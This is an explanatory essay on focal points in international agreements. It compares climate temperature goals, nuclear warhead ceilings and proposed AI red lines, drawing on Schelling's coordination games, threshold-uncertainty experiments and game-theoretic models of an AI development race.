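# Temperature goals, warhead ceilings and AI red lines as focal points for international agreement

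## Focal points and the three kinds of limit

A focal point is an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. In climate policy, governments settled on the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C, and later 1.5°C. In nuclear arms control, Washington and Moscow accepted numerical ceilings on their arsenals. These goals and ceilings gave states something to converge on, with uneven results. Since 2025, campaigners have asked governments to agree on "red lines" for artificial intelligence (AI), limits that no developer or state may cross. Whether such lines could work depends partly on the technology and partly on the older problem of how parties who do not trust each other come to expect the same thing.

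### Meeting in New York

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes asking a few dozen people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place, could not communicate, and knew the other person faced the same puzzle. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When asked to guess the hour as well, nearly everyone chose noon.

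In itself, the booth is no better a meeting place than a hundred others. Each person wants to go wherever the other will go, so neither can use the other's tastes to predict his choice. They need some feature of the situation that each notices and expects the other to notice.

What people notice depends on who they are. Many of the respondents were students at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England attended single-sex colleges. Couples met in New York, and every train from New England ran to Grand Central. Schelling explained this in an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and added that later students almost never answer "Grand Central".

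People also tend to converge on round numbers. When Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would receive if all named the same one, 12 wrote $1,000,000 and only three wrote a figure that was not a power of ten. He explained the same habit in open bargaining by noting that, within some range, each side would rather concede than lose the deal. Each knows this about the other, so almost any figure invites a further push. A negotiator who drops from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he drops to 49, the other side assumes that he will keep conceding. The argument for stopping at the round figure, "If not here, where?", is weak but usable. During the Second World War, the Allied governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency, and ended with a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula,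 so both American power and the formula's simplicity favoured it.

A precedent becomes a focal point by default, because later negotiators find little reason to stop anywhere else, even where the earlier case has no logical bearing on theirs. For example, several Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements converged on a 50–50 split within a few years of the Second World War.

The difference between none and some may matter most for prohibitions. In the Second World War the main belligerents in Europe did not use poison gas against one another on the battlefield, and Schelling doubted that they could have settled on any other rule about gas without talking. "Some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoids. He argued that no limit on the size or targets of nuclear weapons would be as easy to recognise as no use at all, because there are no clear breaks between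 one size or target and the next. Forty-five years later, in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) could point to a long record of non-use. By about 1960 engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, yet governments still treated the small ones as nuclear and left them unused. He was careful not to attribute all of this restraint to the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, since he thought there were more than enough other reasons for it in Korea.

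These results may not carry over fully to treaties, because the respondents were an informal sample and could not speak to one another, while diplomats speak at length. Schelling replied that people who talk still need their expectations to converge, and that the silent games show such convergence is possible. He offered this as an analogy and allowed that people who can talk may settle on different points. He also found that extra detail weakens a focal point. Respondents were given incomes of $100 and $150 and had to split a $25 tax bill without communicating, and most split it in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most split it equally.

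### Two games

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In a coordination game, each party does best by doing its part if the others do theirs. In one of Schelling's puzzles, for example, two players each choose heads or tails and win money only if they match. The first figure in each cell is player A's prize in dollars and the second is player B's.

| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
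|---|---|---|
| A chooses heads | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses tails | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has two, heads–heads and tails–tails, and a focal point can settle which one occurs when the prizes do not. When Schelling gave people the puzzle, 16 of 22 in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's, although B would earn more from tails. Paired at random, these players would match about 58 per cent of the time, a modest gain over the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. A stronger convention helped much more. When three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, 33 of 40 people wrote them alphabetically, including most of those who would get the smallest prize from that order.

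In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game goes back to a 1950 experiment in which two colleagues of its inventors played it a hundred times, and the story about prison sentences came later. Here the players are two states, each of which can restrain itself or defect, and higher numbers are better.

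| | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Now suppose both governments have announced the same conspicuous limit and each sincerely expects the other to keep it. A's best reply is still to defect, since 4 beats 3. There is only one equilibrium, so the focal point has nothing to select among, and the incentive to cheat is unchanged.

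Something else has to change the payoffs, such as the bond described in *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*. In the table above, each state could deposit 2 units with a third party. If only one state defects, the third party gives both deposits to the other. Otherwise, it returns them. A lone defector would then end with 2 and its victim with 3, so each state does better by showing restraint, whatever the other does.

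Repetition can also sustain restraint. Suppose the two states play every year, and one breach ends restraint for good. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year for keeping the line. If a state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, keeping the line is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or when *d* is at least one half. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, so the states again face a coordination problem. A clear line helps because it fixes what counts as cheating. The calculation assumes that each state can see what the other did.

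International relations scholars drew the practical lesson in the 1980s. *Coordination and collaboration* argues that conventions can be enough for coordination, which is self-enforcing, while states in a prisoner's dilemma need more formal arrangements. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) objects to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Real cases tend to mix the two problems, and much of the disagreement about agreed limits is about how much of each is present.

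### A temperature, a ceiling and a prohibition

A temperature goal describes a shared outcome. No single state can meet or breach a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and the limit does not specify how much coal any country may burn. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, defend the goal as a focal point that can motivate and organise practical steps by many actors, though they grant that it does not prescribe individual conduct. They treat climate policy as a coordination problem, whereas it is more often seen as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country wants lower emissions overall but prefers to keep emitting itself. If the more common view is right, a well-known goal will not be enough to make countries cut their emissions.

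A warhead ceiling limits what each party holds. New START, the most recent such treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each government controls its own stock, so it knows from the number alone what it must do. Because 1,550 is not a very round number, the two governments would have been unlikely to settle on it without communicating. But a written treaty can create a focal point where the situation offers none, much as a law can make everyone drive on the right.

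An AI red line is a prohibition, a limit that parties declare must never be crossed. In 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such limits. Some proposed red lines have the simple form of "no gas", such as a ban on giving any AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system is able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Ability comes in degrees, so somebody has to pick a point on a scale and justify choosing it over nearby points.

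### Where danger begins, and which side of the line a case is on

All of these are agreed limits, lines that people chose. A danger threshold is the point at which serious harm begins, which may differ from the agreed limit. Nobody supposes that serious harm begins with the 1,551st warhead. Jaeger and Jaeger reject the view that 2°C separates safety from catastrophe. In the research they reviewed, work on Atlantic currents suggested a higher limit and work on long-run sea level suggested a lower one.

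They compare this to the 50 km/h speed limit in many European cities. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless, and one of 100 would make it too dangerous. Between those extremes, 50 is a better choice than 47 or 53 mainly because it is a round number.

The same street illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Location uncertainty means not knowing where the danger threshold lies. Nobody knows exactly how fast a car can go there before the driver can no longer stop for a child, and the answer changes with the rain and the brakes. Measurement uncertainty means not knowing whether a given case is above or below an agreed limit. A police officer whose radar reads 52, and may be off by 3, knows that the limit is 50 but cannot tell whether the car broke it. Agreeing on 50 lets a city regulate traffic before anyone has resolved the location uncertainty, but it does not reduce the measurement uncertainty.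 If the officer acts only on readings well above 50, some speeding goes unpunished.

Location uncertainty can still undermine cooperation, because a party unsure where disaster begins may gamble that going a little further is safe. In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, this uncertainty turned a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. *Tipping and reference points in climate change games* argues that parties in this position need an agreed reference point even more. The two claims are compatible, but they leave open how much an agreed limit can help cooperation when the danger threshold is unknown.

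### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a temperature, a ceiling and a prohibition:

1. Do the parties refer to the same line?
2. Do they derive obligations from it?
3. Can all of them see a breach?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Does the line survive one?

The opening question determines whether there is a focal point at all, since two governments that use the same words for different limits have not converged on anything. Obligations come next because a well-known limit may not specify what each party must do. A driver who sees a speed limit sign knows how to comply, but a government that endorses 2°C still has to work out, and usually negotiate, its own share of the effort.

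Visibility matters because neither a bond nor the threat of ending restraint can deter a breach that nobody detects. Parties who want a limit to last sometimes take extra steps to show that they are keeping it. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing missions started from North Korea. Schelling recounts that Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

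A breach may lead to a fine, a lost deposit or retaliation. Schelling thought the main sanction for breaking an unwritten limit in war was the risk that limits would collapse, because the side that breaks one may find no other to fall back on, and may weaken those that still hold.

The features that make a line easy to find may also make it less likely to survive a breach. Schelling expected the main inhibition on nuclear weapons in limited war to disappear with their first use, because "no use" would no longer be true. By 2005 he was less sure. He thought the horror might have renewed the taboo, or the weapons might have come to look useful, and he said we do not know which. A limit on a scale, by contrast, can survive being exceeded. Drivers exceed 50 km/h every day and the limit is still 50. Jaeger and Jaeger argue that if the world overshoots 2°C, the number can still guide the effort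 to bring the temperature back down. A skeptic could reply that a limit surviving any number of breaches may no longer constrain anyone, so the fifth question has to be read together with the fourth.

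## What theory and laboratory games show about thresholds

In a prisoner's dilemma, a conspicuous limit leaves the incentive to cheat intact. A danger threshold can remove that incentive if its location is known, because a party that cheats may bring disaster on itself as well as everyone else. The economist Scott Barrett worked out when this happens. He and Astrid Dannenberg then tested the theory with students playing for money at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

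### When safety becomes an equilibrium

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds a threshold to the usual view of climate policy as a prisoner's dilemma. If the world's total emissions cuts fall short of it, every country suffers a large extra loss.

Suppose every government knows where the threshold lies, and all but one are doing their share to stay safe. If the last one holds back, it saves the cost of its cuts but suffers the disaster. It therefore does its share as long as the disaster would be worse for it than making the cuts. The same reasoning applies to every other country, so all of them doing their share is an equilibrium. All of them doing little is also an equilibrium, because no country can prevent the disaster alone. The countries therefore face a coordination game, and a treaty can help by specifying what each should do.

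Barrett illustrates this with a game in which six players have €40 each and must pay in €120 between them, or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they have left. A treaty could ask each player for €20. If one player leaves, the other five do best to pay in only €84 between them. The outsider must then either supply the missing €36 or risk the loss. Either way, the outsider can expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty, so nobody leaves.

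The loss from crossing the threshold has to be large enough, though. In another of Barrett's examples, 20 identical countries need to cut 600 units in total to avoid disaster. The group is better off making the cuts if the disaster would cause each country a loss of at least 50, but avoiding it is an equilibrium only if that loss is about 421 or more. Between those two figures, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they know exactly where the threshold is. This is because cuts also slow gradual warming, and a country that defects still benefits from the other countries' cuts. If the cuts did nothing except prevent the disaster, the two figures would be the same.

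Uncertainty about where the threshold lies weakens the deterrent. If everyone knows the threshold and the group is just reaching it, a country that cuts one unit less triggers the whole loss, but if the threshold could be anywhere in a range, the same choice makes the loss only a little more likely. Countries acting together would respond to this uncertainty by cutting more, to be safe, while those acting separately may cut less.

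### How much uncertainty is too much

The Magdeburg experiments used a simpler version of the model, with constant costs, from which one can calculate exactly how much location uncertainty the parties can tolerate. Each country can make some cheap cuts and some expensive ones, and the cheap ones are not enough to avoid the threshold. Let

- *b* be what each country gains from one unit of cuts, whoever makes it,
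- *cB* be the cost of one expensive unit to the country that makes it,
- *X* be each country's loss if total cuts fall short of the threshold, and
- *Qmin* and *Qmax* be the ends of the range in which the threshold lies, with every point in between equally likely.

Now take a country deciding whether to make one more expensive cut when the total is somewhere inside the range. The extra unit raises the chance of safety by 1/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*), which is worth *X*/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*) to that country. It also brings the ordinary benefit *b*. The unit is worth its cost if

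*b* + *X*/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*) ≥ *cB*,

which rearranges to

*X* ≥ (*cB* − *b*)(*Qmax* − *Qmin*).

Safety is an equilibrium if the loss from disaster is at least the net cost of one expensive unit of cuts multiplied by the width of the uncertain range. The calculation is the same for every unit in the range, so a country willing to make one additional expensive cut is willing to do its full share of reaching *Qmax*, the level at which the danger is gone.

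In the experiments, players represented countries and poker chips represented cuts. *X* was €15, an expensive chip cost €1, and each chip returned €0.05 to every player. The widest tolerable range was therefore 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calls this the dividing line. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip costs a player €1, cuts that player's expected loss by €1.50, and returns another 5 cents. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 80 cents to its buyer. The group would still gain from it, because all ten players receive those 80 cents, but a self-interested player will not buy it.

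The figure of 15.8 is specific to this experiment. If the loss had been €100, players could have tolerated a range of about 105 chips. People who expect a very large catastrophe and think restraint requires only a modest sacrifice should therefore expect cooperation to survive considerable uncertainty about the threshold's location, while those who think restraint requires a very large sacrifice should expect cooperation to break down under such uncertainty.

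### What the students did

Each group had ten players. The experimenters gave each player €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges before deciding how much to give. If the threshold was uncertain, a volunteer then spun a computerised wheel to determine it. The instructions did not mention climate change.

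*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students played a game under four conditions, with ten groups in each.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Mean proposed target | Mean group contribution | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | avoided by 8 of 10 groups |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | avoided by 10 of 10 groups |
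| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for the other |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 167.0 | 79.9 | certain for 7 groups, 80–91% likely for the other 3 |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than pledged. When players did not know the threshold, catastrophe was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four, all of which also suffered it.

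Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. This is encouraging for negotiators, who may disagree about how bad a disaster would be. But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was large enough to make contributing worthwhile. With the threshold at 150, a player who gave nothing instead of a fair share of 15 chips would save €6 and forgo 75 cents in returns, so avoiding any loss above €5.25 justified contributing. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about negotiations in which some governments think the danger is trivial.

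The students' proposals also depended on what they knew. When they knew both the threshold and the loss, 83 per cent proposed exactly 150 chips as the group's target, and 56 per cent gave exactly 15, the equal share. When they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, the group needed 200 chips to be sure of avoiding the loss, but only 29 per cent proposed that. Their answers to a questionnaire suggested that they thought a lower target more credible and so more likely to get others to contribute. But the most common contribution was ten chips, the number available at the lower price, and the next most common was zero. Barrett and Dannenberg saw a parallel with the pledges that governments made after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, which fell short of the governments' own temperature goal.

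For their 2014 study, the two economists narrowed the range step by step to find where cooperation would return. They report on 500 students, including 200 from the earlier experiment, who had played under the first and last conditions in the table below.

| Range of the threshold (chips) | Mean group contribution | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
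| 150 exactly | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 (the others had a 30–80% chance) | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | none (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

The break comes between a range 10 chips wide and one 20 chips wide, as the theory predicts. In the 140–160 condition, the most generous group gave 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Some other results fit the theory less well. Self-interested players should have given nothing when the range was wide, but players gave quite a lot, partly because ten of the chips were so cheap. The share of players who kept their pledges fell steadily, with no sudden drop at the dividing line.

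In the 145–155 condition, complete safety required 155 chips, which ten people cannot split equally in whole chips. Group contributions stayed close to 155 even though players had no obvious number to settle on. Nearly half the players proposed a total of 160, or 16 chips each. They seem to have preferred a target slightly higher than necessary because it gave an obvious equal share, much as Schelling's bargainers preferred round numbers.

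An uncertain threshold still produced more effort than no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, added a condition with no catastrophe, in which chips still brought everyone the usual small return. Groups gave 49 chips on average in this condition, compared with 77 when they knew only that the threshold for catastrophe lay between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150. The extra 28 chips under uncertainty reduced gradual damage, but nearly every group still faced certain catastrophe. Warning people about a danger whose location nobody knows may therefore help, even if it does not get them to safety.

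The figures for 77 and 151 chips match those from 2012, so the three papers are best read as one body of evidence from one laboratory. Experiments elsewhere have not always found such a sharp effect. In their review of earlier work, Barrett and Dannenberg note that more uncertainty reduced contributions only when the range became far wider. Other researchers have found that moderate uncertainty can increase contributions. Most of the earlier games had about five players, who could not communicate and each played under every level of uncertainty, so the designs may explain some of the difference in results.

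### More rounds and early warnings

Governments negotiate repeatedly and can watch what others do between rounds of talks. To imitate this more closely, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, ran a game over ten rounds. Players in groups of six started with €40 each and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each round. If the total missed the threshold, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Players could propose a group target in the first and sixth rounds, and after each round they saw what everyone had paid.

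All the groups that knew the €120 threshold reached it. In an earlier version of the game by Milinski and colleagues, players also knew the threshold but could not communicate, and only half the groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the lack of communication was almost certainly the main reason. If he is right, people need some negotiation to coordinate even when they know the threshold.

Groups that knew only that the threshold lay between €0 and €240 did worse. Contributions were lowest and most erratic when players did not know how likely each point in the range was. To create this kind of uncertainty, Dannenberg and colleagues had one student in another room distribute 50 balls over a blank grid without knowing what they were for. The arrangement of the balls set the odds, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew it. Most real danger thresholds are closer to this condition than to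 Barrett and Dannenberg's wheel, whose odds everyone knew, so the Magdeburg results may be too optimistic in this respect. Even with an uncertain threshold, groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

If uncertainty about the threshold prevents cooperation, better science might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, using the same ten-round game in dollars. Some groups learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent for groups that knew the threshold and 42 per cent for those that faced the full range throughout. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no real difference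 (38 per cent), but one that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61 per cent. With only ten groups in each condition, the increase to 61 per cent could be random, although contributions in the second half of the game were clearly higher than without a warning.

Groups that received the more precise warning could have eliminated the risk by paying $22 per person, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for a group total of about $120, the middle of the new range, which left roughly an even chance of disaster. A warning also has to come early enough to act on, but the best information about a threshold usually comes from getting closer to it.

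Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that location uncertainty does less damage when people play repeatedly, but differences in payoffs complicate the comparison between 42 per cent and the near-certain failure in Magdeburg. In the ten-round game, complete safety across the full range would have cost a group all its money. A group would have maximised its expected earnings by contributing about $107, for a 44 per cent chance of safety. Groups contributed $101 on average, far more than the $11 that pure self-interest would predict, so they cooperated almost as well as they could have. In Magdeburg, complete safety was worth its price to the group, but the players still did not pay it.

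### Unequal players

All the players in these games had the same money, the same costs and the same potential loss. Governments differ in these respects, and even small differences can disrupt coordination. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) studied this using matching games like Schelling's. In one game, players imagined that they had been paired with a University of Chicago student and chose which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. When both players earned the same amount wherever they met, having a conspicuous option often helped them match. When one option paid one player slightly more, the conspicuous option helped much less, and many pairs failed to match.

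Schelling's own results were more encouraging. Most players in the less favoured position still chose heads, though he asked only 22 people on each side. The later experiment suggests that a focal point is weakest when parties prefer different outcomes, as negotiators usually do.

Communication can repair some of this. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three of six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing, leaving three players poor and three rich. Without communication, the rich players continued to pay less than the poor ones. When players could make non-binding pledges, the rich signalled that they would compensate, the poor trusted them, and groups were much more likely to avoid catastrophe. Everyone in that game knew the threshold, however, and pledges between unequal players may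 not work as well when the threshold is uncertain, given how few of the Magdeburg students kept theirs.

One limitation of the experiments is that the players were students, whereas a government answers to voters and industries and has far more than €15 at stake. A bigger concern may be that the players all understood their situation correctly. They knew the rules, the costs and usually the odds, and had no reason to dispute them. The experiments are better evidence about how incentives change at a threshold than about how often real negotiations would succeed.

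### From a danger threshold to an agreed limit

In all of these games, players lost money when their total missed the danger threshold, whatever they had promised one another. An agreed limit has no such built-in penalty. If governments settle on 2°C and serious harm begins at 2.6°C, nothing sudden happens at 2.01°C. Barrett suggests, tongue in cheek, that governments could build a doomsday machine that sets off a catastrophe at a chosen concentration of greenhouse gases, which would turn their agreed limit into a danger threshold.

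The games did include a weak form of agreed limit, the target that players proposed for their group. In the Australian version, the average of these proposals became the group's official target. When the range of possible thresholds was wide, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. But missing the target carried no penalty in itself. None of these experiments let players facing an uncertain threshold adopt a limit on the safe side of it and punish those who broke that limit. So they cannot settle the claim in *Tipping and reference points in climate change games* that an agreed reference point helps most when the danger threshold is uncertain.

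The games also don't test measurement uncertainty. The computer counted every chip and dollar, and players saw exactly what each of the others had given. Parties to an arms treaty, or to an AI agreement that relies on imperfect capability tests, may know where the line is and still disagree about who has crossed it.

Suppose states agree on a limit and attach a penalty *F* to breaking it, and inspectors' errors are spread evenly over *w* units. Near the limit, going one unit further raises the chance of a penalty by 1/*w*, so the expected penalty rises by *F*/*w*. This deters a state only if *F*/*w* is at least what the state would gain from that unit. The condition has the same form as Barrett's, with measurement error replacing uncertainty about where the threshold lies, and if the error doubles, the penalty has to double too. But states can raise a penalty or pay for better instruments,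 while they can do little about where a natural threshold lies or how much harm crossing it would do. This is a deduction that none of these experiments tested.

A treaty can also create a coordination game without referring to a danger threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* gives two examples. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it. A country that would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain from free riding wants to join, provided that enough others have joined. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, limited oil releases from tankers through a technical standard. Some standards become more worthwhile for each country as more countries adopt them, so adoption can spread without anyone having to punish countries that are slow to adopt.

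In Barrett's analysis, trade restrictions can produce the best outcome for the group, while technical standards may achieve only the second best. Both avoid the uncertainty about thresholds that ruined cooperation in the laboratory, because governments can know how staying out of an agreement would affect their trade without knowing how much of a pollutant would cause disaster. The two economists caution that climate change is more complex than the problems these measures address.

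### Models of AI competition

Several recent papers use game theory to study a race to build very powerful AI. They mostly bear on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all, and they do not reproduce Barrett's set-up, in which the parties know that danger begins somewhere in a range of possible efforts.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that must choose between racing towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pausing. The threshold in this model is a level of damage. Each state prefers to pause if it believes an uncontrolled superintelligence would do enough damage, which gives four cases. If both states expect very high damage, they gain nothing real by racing. If both expect low enough damage, each fears the other's head start more than the catastrophe, and they race. Between these extremes, they face a coordination game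 in which both would rather pause together but neither wants to pause alone. In the remaining case, the leader pauses and its rival races. Persuading governments that the danger is greater could therefore move them from a race to a coordination game, just as a larger *X* does in Barrett's model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result about the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In its model, the expected harm from a catastrophe has no effect on when a player deploys its system. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that waits keeps the peace. In the modelled AI race, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because no equivalent of a second strike deters the other side from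 deploying.

The two papers differ on whether one party's restraint reduces the risk, and Barrett's condition shows why this matters. A player buys an expensive chip because it lowers the chance of disaster by 1/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*). If the chip did not lower that chance, *X* would drop out of the calculation and no one would pay, however large the loss. An AI developer who believes that someone else will build the same system anyway is in that position. One who believes that all the serious competitors will hold back if it does is closer to the Magdeburg students with a known threshold, each of whom could ruin the result for everyone. The number of competitors who can reach the dangerous capability, and how many of them an agreement covers, may therefore matter as much as how frightened they are.

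Restraint also depends on how quickly others would notice a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI agreement between two sides, assigning a value of 1 to keeping it and 0 to a catastrophe. The first side to defect has about an even chance of winning the race if the other side detects the breach quickly, and possibly a much better chance if it does not. Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With even odds, defecting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises the chance of winning to 80 per cent, defecting is worth 1.28, which is more than keeping the agreement, even though the risk of catastrophe and the agreed limit are the same.

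## The record of the 2°C and 1.5°C goals

Governments took about 35 years to settle on 2°C, and the justification for it changed several times. The number began as a rough guess by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In papers of 1975 and 1977, he suggested keeping the effects of carbon dioxide within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. He wrote that temperatures 2°C or 3°C above those of the 1970s would take the climate outside anything observed over several hundred thousand years. He offered no data for this and called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". In *Three views of two degrees*, Jaeger and Jaeger report that he told one of them in 2010 that he had forgotten making the suggestion.

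### How 2°C became a shared number

For more than a decade, the 2°C figure played almost no part in climate policy. In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases revived it for a different reason. Its report, published by the Stockholm Environment Institute, described 2°C as a limit above which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. But Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes the researchers' warning that warming of more than 1°C might already set off rapid and unpredictable responses.

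Five years later, the German Advisory Council on Global Change calculated a limit of 2°C from past temperatures. It estimated that over roughly the last 800,000 years, the global average had ranged from 10.4°C in the coldest ice age to 16.1°C in the warmest period between ice ages. The council widened this range by half a degree at each end, which made 16.6°C the highest tolerable temperature. The average in 1995 was about 15.3°C, which left room for another 1.3°C of warming. Adding the 0.7°C that had already occurred by then gives 2°C. The half-degree margin was a judgment. A margin of 0.3°C would have produced a limit of 1.8°C, and a margin of one degree would have produced 2.5°C.

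The council had followed the reasoning of the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who also persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. In 1996 Merkel and the other environment ministers of the European Union declared that global average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. They were the first political body to adopt the limit.

Other governments took longer to adopt the 2°C goal. In the UN climate convention of 1992, they had promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the term. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for individual countries but did not mention 2°C. In 2008 American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a text that Merkel had proposed for the G8 summit of large economies. A year later the G8 recognised "the scientific view" that warming should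 not exceed 2°C, and the leaders who drafted the Copenhagen Accord that December used nearly the same words. The Copenhagen conference only took note of the accord, which contained no commitments that would achieve the goal. Governments formally adopted 2°C at Cancún in 2010.

Jaeger and Jaeger found that politicians believed the 2°C goal was a scientific finding, while the scientists who had introduced it regarded it as a political choice. This confusion probably helped the goal gain acceptance, because a government that would have resisted a European proposal could more easily accept what looked like a scientific result.

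### How 1.5°C joined it

By the time of the Copenhagen summit, small island states were campaigning for a stricter limit of 1.5°C, with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Some of them lie only a few metres above the sea and could not accept a limit that other governments had chosen mainly with larger and richer countries in mind. At Cancún, the island states obtained a promise that governments would review whether 2°C was strict enough. In their 2015 report on that review, experts rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, and proposed treating 2°C as a line to defend while aiming for less warming.

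In Paris that December, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The wording gave the island states their 1.5°C goal and let the other governments keep 2°C. Jaeger and Jaeger had written in 2010 that 2 was a much better focal point than 1.5, and by their reasoning a text with both numbers was worse than one with 2 alone.

Governments also asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to study the lower limit. Its 2018 special report estimated that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. It also found that staying at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. The 1.5°C limit had entered a treaty three years before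 scientists published their main assessment of it. After 2018, campaigners and many governments treated 1.5°C as the goal and 2°C as the fallback.

### Three views of 2°C

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three ways of justifying 2°C: as a danger threshold (the catastrophe view), as the best balance between the costs of climate policy and the damage avoided (the cost-benefit view), and as a number people can organise around (the focal point view).

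Different catastrophes imply different limits, which is a problem for the catastrophe view. Experts put the chance that an important system of Atlantic currents would collapse this century anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, and simulations suggested that warming of up to 2.5°C would not cause it. The study that the Jaegers relied on also projected fairly small economic losses from a collapse. That part of their evidence is now dated. In 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) listed these currents among the systems whose tipping could "reshape the world forever". Sea level implies a lower limit. In the distant past it changed by about 20 metres for each degree of temperature change, so warming of 2°C could eventually raise it by more than 30 metres, although over millennia. On that reasoning, even the greenhouse gas concentrations of 2010 were too high.

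A cost-benefit analyst looks for the temperature at which preventing a little more warming would cost as much as the damage it avoids. In 2008 Nordhaus's model put this optimum at about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. A 2005 European Commission paper claimed that the benefits of a 2°C limit exceeded its costs, but the Jaegers showed that its figures did not support 2°C in particular. They calculated that tightening the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would avoid damage worth 0.5 per cent of world output in 2100, at a cost of 0.07 per cent. Benefits seven times the cost would justify a stricter limit, perhaps 1°C or even 0.5°C. The Jaegers could also construct cost and damage curves that made 2°C the optimum, but they saw no strong reason to prefer those curves to Nordhaus's.

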